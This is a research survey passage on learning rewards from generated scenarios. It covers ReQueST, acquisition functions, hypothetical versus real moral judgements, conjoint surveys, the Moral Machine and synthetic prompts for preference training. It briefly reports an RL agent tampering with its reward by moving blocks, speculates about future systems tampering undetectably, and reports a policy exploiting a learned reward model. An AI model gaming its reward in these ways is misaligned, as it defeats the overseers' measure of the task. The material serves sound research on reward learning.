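One reason to be careful with these results is that the generators already covered the test conditions. The digit generator had trained on images of all ten digits, including the five reserved for the test. Reddy and colleagues did this deliberately, to simplify the experiment and let ReQueST produce those digits. In navigation, they wrote the model of movement by hand, and a question could place the agent anywhere on the map. The experiments therefore show that a learner can get useful labels for situations its generator can already produce, but not that a generator will produce situations missing from its training data.

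Even with a generator that can produce every situation, the learner still has to search for the useful ones. Wang and Dughmi construct a class of functions for which two well-chosen questions determine the labels of any set of points, yet any learner that chooses its own questions needs polynomially many. Similarly, a few labels could confirm the position of a small trap on a large map, but the learner would first have to find it.

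The other reason is that unrealistic questions did not make the simulated raters give wrong or inconsistent answers, which was the main problem with such questions in 1992. For digits, the rater was a classifier trained on all the labelled images, and it would return a digit for any image, however blurry. In the other tasks, a program applied the true reward.

### How realistic a question should be

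The best value of λ differed by task. An intermediate value worked best for digits, and λ = ∞ worked best for car racing. In navigation, the search needed λ = 0, because the trap was far from where the agent started and a realistic question would never have reached it. Reddy and colleagues describe this comparison as a sanity check, since they had set up the task so that ignoring realism would work and insisting on it would not.

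The proposed explanation for the difference is how much deployment differs from training. When the two differ greatly, unlikely trajectories are worth asking about because the agent may encounter them later, but when they are similar, such questions use up labels on situations that won't occur. A developer who doesn't know how different deployment will be therefore can't choose λ with confidence.

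In car racing, the basic search produced incomprehensible trajectories even with high values of λ. To get clearer ones, Reddy and colleagues had to start each trajectory from a real recorded state and limit how the search could use the model's predictions. A person probably couldn't have labelled the confusing trajectories, although the simulated rater could have. The best λ for human raters is therefore probably higher than these experiments suggest.

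A high λ also causes a problem, because the realism term pushes the search away from some of the cases that the developer most wants people to judge. A generative model gives low probability to whatever was rare in its training data, and dangerous situations are usually rare.

### Human contractors in a 3D game

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested ReQueST using recordings and ratings from people. The agent saw a 3D arena from a first-person view and had to eat three apples, one behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version, the agent could fall off the edge of the arena. In the other, the distance between two blocks determined the reward the environment sent to the agent, so moving a block tampered with the reward.

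Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena, with instructions to go everywhere but stay safe. Their 160 person-hours produced 15,000 recordings, from which a neural network learned to predict how the view would change after each action. The network generated short videos of simulated behaviour. A contractor watched each video and drew a curve, called a reward sketch, to show how well the agent was doing at each moment. The first 500 sketches covered random behaviour and took eight hours. Another 200 covered behaviour that the reward model rated especially high or low, and took two hours. About 94% of the human time therefore went into training the generator, which a developer could reuse for other tasks in the same environment.

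In the version with the edge, the trained ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. A random agent ate one and fell off in about half its attempts. A standard reinforcement learning agent, which received the true reward, learned to eat all three but fell at least 900 times during training. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, depending on the size of the arena, all of them caused by contractors' mistakes during exploration. In the version with blocks, the standard agent learned to push the blocks apart, which kept its reward high for the rest of the episode, and hardly did the task. Only the ReQueST agent learned to collect apples.

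Rahtz and colleagues also removed every recording in which a contractor had fallen or touched a block, retrained the generator and collected new sketches. The agent's safety didn't change significantly. Contractors gave the lowest score as soon as the agent got too close to the edge, so the reward model could learn to avoid falls without an example of one. This depends on a visible approach to danger. In their example, a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe almost instantly.

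The form of the rating also mattered. When contractors used labels for good, neutral and unsafe behaviour instead of curves, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random videos showed the agent eating an apple, so there were few "good" labels to learn from. Many more videos are informative with curves, because a curve can rise as the agent approaches an apple.

### What the contractors could and could not judge

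The generated videos were often unclear. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long sequences sometimes dissolved into a jumble of colours. Contractors had to treat a partly visible apple as absent and draw a zero if a video was too blurry to follow. They also had to draw a zero when no apple was in view and no danger was nearby, so they could not record the difference between "nothing is happening" and "I can't tell", which the "I don't know" answer was meant to preserve. Rahtz and colleagues suspect that poor video quality was the main cause of errors in the reward model.

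They also found that a reward model's error on held-out sketches poorly predicted how well the agent would do. One reason was that the videos contractors rated didn't necessarily show the states the agent would visit later. They ended up choosing the reward model's settings by running agents in the actual game. They point out that a developer couldn't do this where failures have serious consequences, so the results may be somewhat better than the method would achieve without such tests.

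This experiment comes closer than most to testing the whole process from invented scenario to deployment. People judged generated videos, a reward model learned from their judgements, and the agent then acted in a separate environment. But that environment was also a computer game, and the instructions specified what score to give at each distance from an apple or a hazard. The contractors were estimating distances rather than deciding what they valued, so the study doesn't test whether people judge invented situations by the same standards as real ones.

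Rahtz and colleagues' main assumption about raters is that they can recognise when behaviour is unsafe or about to become so. They think this is reasonable for current practical tasks but possibly too strong for future systems, which might tamper with their rewards in ways that people can't detect. Better video would make visible hazards easier to judge but would not solve this problem, because a rater can watch a perfectly realistic video of harmful behaviour and see nothing wrong.

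### Why an optimal question can be unanswerable

A question can also be hard because its options are too alike, even when the rater sees everything clearly. Suppose a household robot is learning how fast to move, and any speed up to 10 metres per second seems equally likely to be right. Asking someone to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 would split the possibilities in half, but hardly anyone could tell the two speeds apart. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to criticise a popular acquisition function called volume removal.

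Volume removal favours the question whose answer should eliminate the most possible rewards. In practice, a learner computes it from the average chance of each answer over all the rewards it considers possible:

volume removal score = 1 − Σ (average chance of each answer)²

With two options, the score reaches its maximum of 0.5 whenever each answer has an average chance of 50%. Two identical options meet this condition, because a person who sees no difference picks each one half the time. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with identical options always gets the highest possible score, although the answer reveals nothing. They suggest that the method works in practice only because the search usually gets stuck on another question first.

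Information gain avoids the problem because it subtracts the person's own uncertainty:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | reward)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is how uncertain the answer would remain if the learner already knew what the person valued. The fruit grid from the discussion of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries to find out what a pear is worth, shows the difference:

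| Question | Volume removal score | Learner's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical routes | 0.500 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Apple or pear, open grid | 0.112 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Apple or pear, grid with the wall | 0.493 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| An ideal question, which splits the possibilities evenly and has an obvious answer for every owner | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

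Volume removal gives the two identical routes the same score as the ideal question, and a slightly higher score than the useful question about the grid with the wall. Information gain ranks the identical routes last.

ReQueST's measure of disagreement has the same structure. It averages the KL divergence of each network's prediction from the group's average prediction. This equals the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. The score is zero if all four networks agree that an image is equally likely to be a 5 or a 7, and it is as high as it can be for two digits if two networks are sure the image is a 5 and the other two are sure it is a 7. In the digit task, the images with the highest scores looked ambiguous but coherent.

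### Testing easier questions on people

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two acquisition functions on four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, driving, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching past obstacles with a robot arm. For each task, they created 100 simulated raters with random preferences and had the learner choose from 500,000 possible questions. Unlike ReQueST's simulated raters, these sometimes answered wrongly, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula. With information gain, the learner learned faster on all four tasks and the raters gave fewer wrong answers.

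The learner also did better when raters could answer "about equal". In the model Bıyık and colleagues used, a rater gives this answer 46% of the time if the options are equally good and 10% of the time if their rewards differ by 3. Allowing this answer reduced the number of wrong answers, and on three of the four tasks the "about equal" answers themselves helped the learner, so they are often worth keeping as data. Bıyık and colleagues also gave each question a cost and proved that the learner should stop asking when no remaining question is worth more than its cost.

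Fifteen people then answered questions about the driving and tossing simulations, and twelve answered questions about a real robot arm. Each participant got 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each one.

| Measure | Result with information gain | Statistical significance |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of choosing, on a seven-point scale | Easier on all three tasks | p < 0.005 |
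| Questions whose options looked the same | Fewer in driving and tossing | p < 0.05 and p < 0.005 |
| Which final behaviour matched the participant's preferences better | Preferred in driving and tossing, the two tasks tested | p < 0.05 |

The last result matters most for reward learning because it concerns the behaviour that the learned reward produces, not just how pleasant the questions were. However, participants ranked the task's relevant features before starting, to encourage consistent answers. People who hadn't thought about their preferences beforehand might have found the questions harder.

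Information gain also depends on an accurate model of the person, as Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge. Their model assumes that a choice is hard only when the options are close in value, so it would treat a choice between two very different trajectories as easy even if the video were too blurry to follow. ReQueST's realism term can help with blurry or impossible scenes, but not with options that are too alike, so a generator that builds comparisons for people needs both information gain and a realism term. Neither can identify a rater who understands the question and answers without hesitation, but would have answered differently in a real situation.

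## Whether people judge invented situations as they judge real ones

A rater can fully understand an invented case and still judge it differently from a real one. Reweighting can't correct this kind of concept shift. Researchers look for it by comparing people's answers about invented cases with answers that the same or similar people give about real cases.

### Preferences learned from a language model's questions

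Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, ran one of the most direct tests with a language model as the generator. In their method, generative active task elicitation, the model asks a person questions, takes the earlier answers into account when writing the next one, and then uses the transcript to predict how the person will judge new cases. Each of the 388 participants had up to five minutes to convey their preferences on one task. Some answered questions from GPT-4, which came in one of three forms:

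- an invented example to label, such as a made-up article about fusion cuisine
- a yes-or-no question, such as whether the person likes articles about health
- an open-ended question, such as what hobbies the person has and why they appeal

Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences or, in the article task only, labelled real articles from a pool. Everyone then judged a set of test cases.

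| Task | Test cases | Open-ended questions against the other approaches | Forms of question that significantly beat asking nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which online articles the person would read | 16 real articles | Better than a written paragraph or labels on pool articles | All three |
| When it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread | 28 situations the researchers wrote | About as good as a written paragraph | All three |
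| Which strings look like valid email addresses | 54 strings the researchers wrote | Better than a written paragraph | Invented examples only |

The score in these comparisons is the probability that GPT-4 assigned to the person's actual answer. If GPT-4 gave "yes" a probability of 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 for no. Li and colleagues measured how much this score rose minute by minute, so methods that raised the score early did better than methods that reached the same level later. At the end of the five minutes, the questioning methods were still generally ahead, but not always significantly.

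The article task also allows a comparison between invented and real examples. Thirty people labelled articles that GPT-4 had made up, 30 labelled random articles from a pool of 160,000, and 31 labelled pool articles that a program drew in turn from 15 clusters of similar articles. In the 2023 version of the paper, Li and colleagues report that the language-model methods significantly improved on both kinds of pool labelling, and they single out open-ended questions. The result is better evidence for letting people explain themselves than for inventing examples. Even a clear advantage for invented examples would be hard to interpret, because GPT-4 could adapt each new example to the person's earlier answers, while the program worked through its clusters regardless of the answers.

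In the article task, people's labels for invented articles helped predict their labels for real ones. But participants saw only a title, a source and a one-paragraph description, and said whether they would like to read the article. Nobody checked whether they would have clicked on it. The bread and email tasks tested predictions only on other invented cases, so they can't show whether people's judgements of invented cases carry over to real ones.

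The study gives a reason to prefer specific cases to general rules. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu. In the email task, predictions based on people's written descriptions were slightly worse than predictions made without any information from them. People who described their taste in articles rated their coverage of the important points at 5.3 out of 7, but lowered this to 3.9 after seeing the test cases.

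Li and colleagues also checked whether the questioning had changed people's views, and found that about the same share of people said yes to each test case whether or not they had talked to a model. When language models played invented characters in place of the participants, their results were a good guide to which methods worked best for articles and emails, but not for moral judgements. Simulated raters may therefore be least reliable on moral questions, where developers most need to know what people think.

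### What people say and do in a trolley dilemma

Moral choices with real consequences are a harder test of whether people judge invented situations as they judge real ones. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) brought students one at a time into a room with five mice in one cage and a single mouse in another. The experimenter said that in 20 seconds the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal electric shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse received a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards. Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16% did not press the button. Another 83 students read a description of the same scene, and 34% of them said they would not press it.

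This gap matters for a reward model trained on everybody's pooled answers. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if 66% of people would press the button, pressing it scores 0.66 higher than not pressing it. If 84% would press it, the difference is 1.66. A model trained on the readers' answers would therefore score pressing higher, as would one trained on the real choices, but by less than half as much. If pressing the button also had a side effect worth −1, the first model would score pressing below not pressing, and the second would still score it above.

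An assistant that adapts to each user also needs to know whether that user's answers predict what they do. All the students had rated on a five-point scale how appropriate it was to sacrifice one to save several in ten hypothetical dilemmas. Among the readers, each extra point multiplied the odds of pressing the button by 2.14, enough to raise a 66% chance to 81%. Among the students at the cages, each point multiplied the odds by only 1.35, enough to raise an 84% chance to 88%, and the effect was not statistically significant. The ratings did predict how much these students doubted their decision and how uncomfortable they felt.

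Evans and Brandt (2019) objected that a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other do not show that the groups differ. When they tested the difference directly, it was not significant. Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted the point in their reply and added that, with 275 people, the study had less than a 50% chance of detecting even a medium-sized difference of this kind. The objection doesn't affect the gap between 16% and 34%, which was significant.

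Other features of the design could have contributed to that gap. The students at the cages had 20 seconds to act, and one or two weeks had passed since they rated the ten dilemmas. The readers got the mouse question after finishing the dilemmas, which may have made their answers more consistent. The students at the cages also had doubts about the shocks. On average, they were 55% certain that no shocks would come. Only 12 were completely certain, and leaving them out did not change the results.

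Real behaviour may also be the wrong standard for a rater's judgement. Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, distinguish what people do from what they judge to be right, and the mouse experiment measured only what people do. A rater judges what an assistant has done, which is closer to judging another person than to pressing the button. But in Colman and colleagues' experiments, in which quiz winnings were at stake, people's moral judgements also differed between the hypothetical and the real case.

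### Later experiments with people and money

Bostyn and colleagues later repeated the experiment with human volunteers. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, participants chose between letting two people receive a painful shock and giving it to a third person instead. In Dickinson's *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (2026), participants saw bags of money on trolley tracks, each representing another participant's $1 bonus, and could pull a lever to change which bags the trolley destroyed. They knew that one of their 15 choices might be carried out. All of them had answered ordinary trolley dilemmas for an earlier study.

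| Study | People who faced the real dilemma | When they gave their hypothetical answers | What was at stake | Did those answers predict real choices? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostyn and colleagues, mice | 192 | One to two weeks earlier | Shocks to mice (not delivered) | Not significantly |
| *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* | 794 | Two weeks earlier | Shocks to people | Moderately |
| Dickinson | 301 | Four to five years earlier | Other people's $1 bonuses | Yes, significantly |

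Differences in design may explain much of the disagreement. The mouse study recorded one yes-or-no choice per person, and 84% of people made the same choice, which left little variation to predict. Dickinson recorded 15 choices per person, and the real task looked much like the hypothetical one, with tracks and a lever on a screen. The experiment with human volunteers had four times as many participants as the mouse study, so it could detect a weaker link. The link was also weak in practical terms. Bostyn calls it "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, an essay for a general audience.

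In both the money experiment and the mouse experiment, some personality traits that were related to people's hypothetical answers did not predict their real choices in the same way. For example, students with more psychopathic traits were more willing to sacrifice one to save several in hypothetical dilemmas, but they were no more likely to press the button. People's hypothetical answers may therefore depend partly on the fact that the situation is hypothetical.

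The participants in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* faced the same choice twice. After watching the shocks that their first decision caused, about a third of them switched, mostly to share the pain more evenly. Others said that suffering together seemed less bad than suffering alone, or that they did not want to be responsible for choosing a victim. A written dilemma that begins with strangers on a track leaves out who has already suffered. Some apparent concept shift may come from missing information, like the hidden context described in an earlier section. If so, a generator can reduce it by including the situation's history, but it can't reduce the difference between imagining a person's pain and causing it.

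### Prices and votes

Economists have studied the same problem for decades, because governments and companies often ask people what they would pay for things that aren't yet for sale. Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would pay and what they do pay when the money is real. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, combined 28 studies that had used the same method to measure both amounts. Across 83 comparisons, the median hypothetical amount was 1.35 times the real one, and a few ratios were far larger. For consumer goods, Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, found that people overstated what they would pay by about 21% on average.

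If people exaggerated every value by the same proportion, a reward model trained on comparisons would still rank the options correctly. But an earlier meta-analysis by List and Gallet (2001) found less exaggeration for private goods than for public ones, and uneven exaggeration can change the ranking. Suppose a person would actually pay $10 to protect a wetland and $12 for a better phone contract. If they overstate only the first by 35%, the wetland appears to be worth $13.50 and ranks first. Raters could make a similar mistake if they favour the more principled of two responses when someone else would bear the inconvenience.

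Surveys can also match real decisions closely. Some Swiss municipalities used to decide individual foreign residents' citizenship applications by referendum. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant's age, education, country of origin and other characteristics. For *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) showed descriptions of invented applicants to a sample from the same population. They compared each characteristic's effect on support in the survey with its effect in the real votes.

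The best design was a paired conjoint survey, in which a program combines characteristics at random to create two applicants and people evaluate them side by side. On average, its estimates were within 2 percentage points of the effects in the real votes. This is encouraging for RLHF, which also relies on side-by-side comparisons. However, the real decision was unusually similar to the survey, because in both cases people read a short description of a stranger and gave an opinion, and the result mattered much more to the applicant than to them. A rater who reads a transcript is in much the same position as a supervisor who later reads a similar one, but a rater who reads about a medical emergency is in a different position from a patient who is having one.

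The Swiss comparison measures the effect of each characteristic, and those effects could match real ones even if people were more generous overall in the survey. The payment studies measure absolute amounts, which a general tendency to exaggerate affects directly. Hypothetical ratings may therefore be more trustworthy for learning which features of a response people value than for deciding whether a response is good enough to give.

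### When the generator's mix looks like a change of mind

A survey can disagree with real decisions even if people judge invented cases as they would judge real ones. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022) explain why in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*. The usual result of a conjoint survey is the average marginal component effect, which is how much one characteristic changes people's choices, averaged over the combinations of other characteristics in the generated profiles. Most surveys draw every combination with equal probability, although some are common in the real world and others hardly exist.

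Suppose that speaking the local language raises support for newly arrived applicants by 30 points, and for long-term residents by 10 points. If a generator makes half of its applicants new arrivals, the average effect is 20 points. If only a tenth of real applicants are new arrivals, the average effect in real votes is 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 10, or 12 points. People judge each applicant the same way in both cases, but a researcher who compared 20 with 12 might conclude that they care less about language when they really vote.

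De la Cuesta and colleagues show that the choice of distribution can substantially change the results of published surveys. They propose either building the generator so that profiles occur as often as they do in the population of interest, or adjusting the estimates afterwards, much as importance weights correct a reward model's training average. Both corrections require data on how common the real combinations are. A developer who suspects concept shift should make one of these corrections first, because any remaining disagreement is then more likely to come from people's judgements.

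### The Moral Machine

The best-known attempt to collect moral judgements of generated scenarios is the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars. Each scenario showed a car whose brakes had failed, and visitors chose whether it should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. A program varied the number of characters in each group, their age, sex, fitness, social status and species, and whether they were crossing the road legally.

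In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2018) used answers from 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website to learn a model of each person's preferences. They then combined these models into a system that could choose between outcomes in new dilemmas. This method is close to training a reward model, although no real car used the system.

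Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that visitors could not answer that the car should treat people equally. When Bigman and Gray offered that answer for similar trade-offs, most people chose it over favouring one group because of traits such as gender or social status.

A forced choice can hide the view that a car should ignore gender when choosing whom to spare. Suppose 80% of people hold this view and 20% think the car should spare women. If people in the first group have to choose and do so at random, half of them will spare the women. The women are then spared in 40% + 20% = 60% of answers. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these answers would assign sparing women a reward 0.41 higher than sparing men. A policy that maximised this reward would spare the women every time, and 80% of people would object to it.

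An "about equal" button, like the one that helped the robot learners in the previous section, would solve only part of this problem. It would reduce the learned difference by showing that many people had no preference between the two outcomes. But a person who doesn't mind which group the car spares and a person who believes in equal treatment could both press it, and only the first could accept a car that always spares women. Distinguishing them would require asking raters to compare rules for the car, or showing them how it behaves over many cases.

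The generated scenarios differ from real driving in other ways too. The game specifies who everyone is and exactly who will die, whereas a real car has to estimate both and can often brake. The program also combined characteristics to separate their effects, not to match how often they occur together in accidents. De la Cuesta and colleagues' method offers no obvious way to correct this, because nobody has recorded how often real cars have to choose between a group of doctors and a group of pets. There is also no equivalent of the Swiss referendums, in which the same public made the same decisions for real. The results are good evidence of how visitors to the website answered forced questions about imaginary crashes, but much weaker evidence of how people want cars to behave.

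### Why a realism rating is not enough

Developers who generate scenarios sometimes ask people whether the scenarios seem realistic. Petrova and Burden (2026) did this in *Pressure Reveals Character* for a collection of 904 scenarios that test how language models behave under pressure. They asked 100 people to rate a sample of 100 scenarios from 1 to 5, and five people rated each scenario.

| What people rated | Average score |
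|---|---|
| Clarity of the user's intention | 4.35 |
| Importance of handling the scenario well | 4.23 |
| Whether it tests the behaviour it is meant to test | 4.17 |
| Whether the exchange feels natural | 3.91 |
| How likely it is to occur in real use | 3.86 |
| Average of all five, reported as "overall realism" | 4.10 |

Only naturalness and likelihood directly concern realism, and they average about 3.9. Petrova and Burden explain that some scenarios are deliberate attacks, which are less typical of everyday use. The collection also includes scenarios that people wrote by hand, and human reviewers had already screened the generated ones for realism, so the figures don't describe the generator's raw output.

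Even a perfect score would not show whether judgements transfer to real situations, because it describes the scenario and not the rater's judgement of it. In the mouse experiment, some students read an accurate description of a situation that other students at their university faced, but the proportion who refused to press the button was twice as high among those who read the description as among those who faced the cages. Dickinson's trolleys were very unrealistic, yet people's answers to dilemmas of that kind predicted choices about real money years later.

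Realism ratings also can't show whether a generator produces different kinds of scenarios in realistic proportions, because people rate one scenario at a time. If half of the scenarios were medical emergencies, each could deserve a 5 even though emergencies were rare in deployment.

Petrova and Burden also compared human scores for 50 of the models' conversations with scores from a model judge, Claude Opus 4.5. The scores correlated strongly, at 0.84. But when people and the judge had to choose which listed faults a conversation contained, their choices hardly overlapped, with an agreement score of 0.11 out of 1. People and the judge can therefore reach similar verdicts for different reasons, and could disagree when those reasons support different verdicts. Both also judged the same artificial conversations, so their agreement can't show how either would judge a real one.

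A direct test of transfer would use situations that have already happened. Users could rate an assistant's answer after acting on it, while other people rated the same answer from a written account of the situation. The developer could then train one reward model on each set of ratings and see where the two reward different behaviour. Both sets would cover the same situations, so a difference in the mix of situations couldn't explain any disagreement. Some users would also need to rate the same answer twice to show how often people disagree with themselves, because only disagreement beyond that level would be evidence of concept shift.

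## Training language models on generated prompts compared with real ones

A developer can measure the combined effect of generated scenarios by training one language model on generated prompts and another on real ones, then testing both on real prompts. In most experiments close to this design, reward models or other language models judge the responses in both training and testing, so the experiments don't test human judgement.

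Many of the experiments use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model to them. For a prompt x with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻,

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))])

Here π is a response's probability under the model being trained, and π₀ is its probability under the starting model. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with β × log(π/π₀) in place of the reward, so the mix of prompts affects the policy directly, just as it would affect a reward model. The preference labels often still come from an existing reward model.

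### How developers generate prompts

One way to generate prompts is to show a language model a few examples and ask for more like them, as in the Self-Instruct method. This takes little human effort, but the examples largely determine which topics the new prompts cover.

Developers can also rewrite prompts they already have. WizardLM instructs a language model either to make a prompt more demanding or to write a new, related one. "Write a poem about autumn" might become "Write a fourteen-line poem about autumn without naming a colour", or lead to a request for a wedding toast. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (2026) starts with a response that failed its original prompt and has a teacher model write a new prompt that the response does satisfy. Automatic filters discard ambiguous or unsafe cases, and people audit only a sample of the new prompts.

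The most elaborate methods add a creator that searches for prompts the model can still learn a lot from, much like the teacher in unsupervised environment design.

### The same model trained on real and synthetic prompts

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared real and synthetic prompts directly in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*. They first trained Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, to imitate a larger model's answers to 100,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They then trained two versions of the resulting model on preferences, one with 120,000 other prompts from the same collection and the other with prompts that a language model had written. Both versions learned from the starting model's own responses.

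The judge was a large reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became the preferred one and a random response became the rejected one. The same reward model evaluated the finished models. A model's win rate is how often its responses scored higher than the starting model's. The table gives averages over three runs with 95% confidence intervals.

| Test prompts | Win rate, trained on real | Win rate, trained on synthetic | Score, trained on real | Score, trained on synthetic |
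|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real chat, also used to choose settings | 71.9 ± 2.0% | 69.6 ± 0.8% | 5.498 ± 0.005 | 5.465 ± 0.006 |
| Real chat, held out | 70.5 ± 1.2% | 67.3 ± 1.0% | 5.503 ± 0.016 | 5.487 ± 0.008 |
| AlpacaEval, 805 general instructions | 71.6 ± 2.0% | 73.3 ± 1.1% | 5.600 ± 0.006 | 5.635 ± 0.015 |

Training on real prompts improved the model slightly more on held-out real chat prompts, and training on synthetic prompts improved it slightly more on AlpacaEval. Measured from the starting model's scores of 5.284 on chat and 5.383 on AlpacaEval, synthetic prompts gave 93% of the improvement that real prompts gave on chat, and 16% more improvement on AlpacaEval. Training on real prompts was also ahead on chat in the plots of progress during training. On MT-Bench, a smaller benchmark with a different language model as judge, the scores fluctuated too much to show which was better.

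One explanation is that training works best on prompts that resemble the test, whoever wrote them. But the two sets of prompts may have differed in more than who wrote them. Sun and colleagues don't give the size of the synthetic set or compare the sets' topics, length and difficulty. They used real chat prompts to choose the training settings and when to stop, and the starting model had already trained on prompts from the real collection. A cleaner experiment would match the two sets for size, topic and difficulty, then test on real prompts from a source that neither model had seen.

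The experiment also defines the judge's verdicts as correct, so it can't show whether a reward model trained on ratings of responses to synthetic prompts would accurately score responses to real ones.

### How eva creates its own prompts

In the Sun experiment, the prompts stayed the same throughout training. Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, present a method called eva, which changes them as the model learns. A creator supplies the prompts and a solver, the model in training, answers them. Each round has five steps:

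1. The solver writes several responses to every prompt in the current set, and a reward model scores them.
2. The creator gives each prompt an informativeness score, which is the gap between its best and worst responses.
3. The creator samples prompts with probability proportional to this score.
4. A language model rewrites the sampled prompts, by default with WizardLM's instructions.
5. The solver answers the new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the solver trains to prefer the best answer to the worst.

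In symbols, the score is

informativeness(x) = max r(x, y) − min r(x, y), over the sampled responses y

If four responses score 2, 3, 3 and 8, the gap is 6, and the creator is three times as likely to pick that prompt as one with a gap of 2. The gap approximates regret by using the solver's best response instead of the best possible one. If all four responses score 2, the gap is zero even if a far better answer exists, much as in the keys-and-chests game. A second version of eva updates the prompts continually during training and measures the gap from the average response instead of the worst.

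Ye and colleagues started with Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset whose prompts people mostly wrote. A reward model, ArmoRM-8B, gave the scores, and language models judged the results, so no person judged any responses. After one round of ordinary training, they ran a second round with either evolved prompts or new prompts from UltraFeedback. The starting model's win rate was 41.3% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts drawn from real users' questions.

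| Training method | After the first round | Second round, evolved prompts | Second round, new human prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.6 | 60.1 | 59.8 |
| SPPO | 55.7 | 58.9 | 57.7 |
| SimPO | 52.3 | 60.7 | 54.6 |
| ORPO | 54.8 | 60.3 | 57.2 |

Evolved prompts did better with all four methods, though the difference with DPO was only 0.3 points and the table has no error bars. With RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that generates responses during training, eva raised the win rate from 52.6% to 62.4%.

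On AlpacaEval, the evolved prompts added only 0.3 to 2.2 points. This may be because eva makes prompts harder. A language model rated the original prompts 2.90 out of 5 for complexity and the evolved ones 3.84 after one round, and prompts from later rounds included more mathematics and coding. The evolved prompts may therefore have been more like Arena-Hard than like ordinary requests. The comparison with human prompts also mixes the effect of generating prompts with the effect of selecting them, because the creator selected its prompts for informativeness and nobody selected the new human ones.

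Further tests with DPO separate selecting from rewriting:

| Second round | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6 | 55.0 |
| Select informative prompts, no rewriting | 55.3 | 54.2 |
| Rewrite prompts chosen at random | 57.5 | 53.4 |
| Select informative prompts and rewrite them | 60.1 | 55.4 |
| Favour uninformative prompts and rewrite them | 52.3 | 53.8 |

Rewriting contributed more than selection on Arena-Hard. On AlpacaEval, rewriting random prompts made the model slightly worse, and only the full method did better than stopping after the first round.

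### A fixed reward model and changing prompts

ArmoRM stays fixed while the prompts it scores become harder and less like the original collection. Ye and colleagues treat its scores as correct in their analysis, but they acknowledge that eva can produce prompts outside the reward model's training distribution, and that the model would then need continual retraining. Their main experiments do not measure ArmoRM's accuracy on the evolved prompts, and no such measurement has been found elsewhere. Its accuracy on familiar prompts guarantees little about the evolved ones, because the covariate-shift bound loosens as prompts move away from the training data.

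The informativeness score could make the problem worse because it comes from the same reward model. Suppose four responses are equally good, but ArmoRM gives three of them a 3 and mistakenly gives the fourth an 8. The gap is 5, so the creator is likely to pick this prompt and produce variations on it. The solver then learns to imitate the overrated response.

Some evidence suggests that this did not ruin the results. Scores still improved on benchmarks whose judges were not the reward model used in training, and the gains on AlpacaEval were larger when Ye and colleagues used better reward models. But the benchmarks would not detect any mistake that ArmoRM and the benchmark judges shared.

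Reward models can fail even when the prompts come from a single source. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues trained a new reward model on the Nemotron model's choices on real chat prompts, then trained an 8B policy against it. The policy's win rate was 57.3%, compared with 78.6% for one trained against the Nemotron model itself. During training, the new reward model's scores kept rising while the Nemotron model's scores fell. Changing the prompts as well would add a second source of error.

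Standard benchmarks may not reveal how large that error is. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) explains that during policy training, a reward model scores only the current policy's responses to the training prompts, so its accuracy on other material can be misleading. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on new human-written prompts instead of prompts from existing evaluations. The models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench. But the new benchmark is deliberately harder, so unfamiliar prompts explain at most part of the drop.

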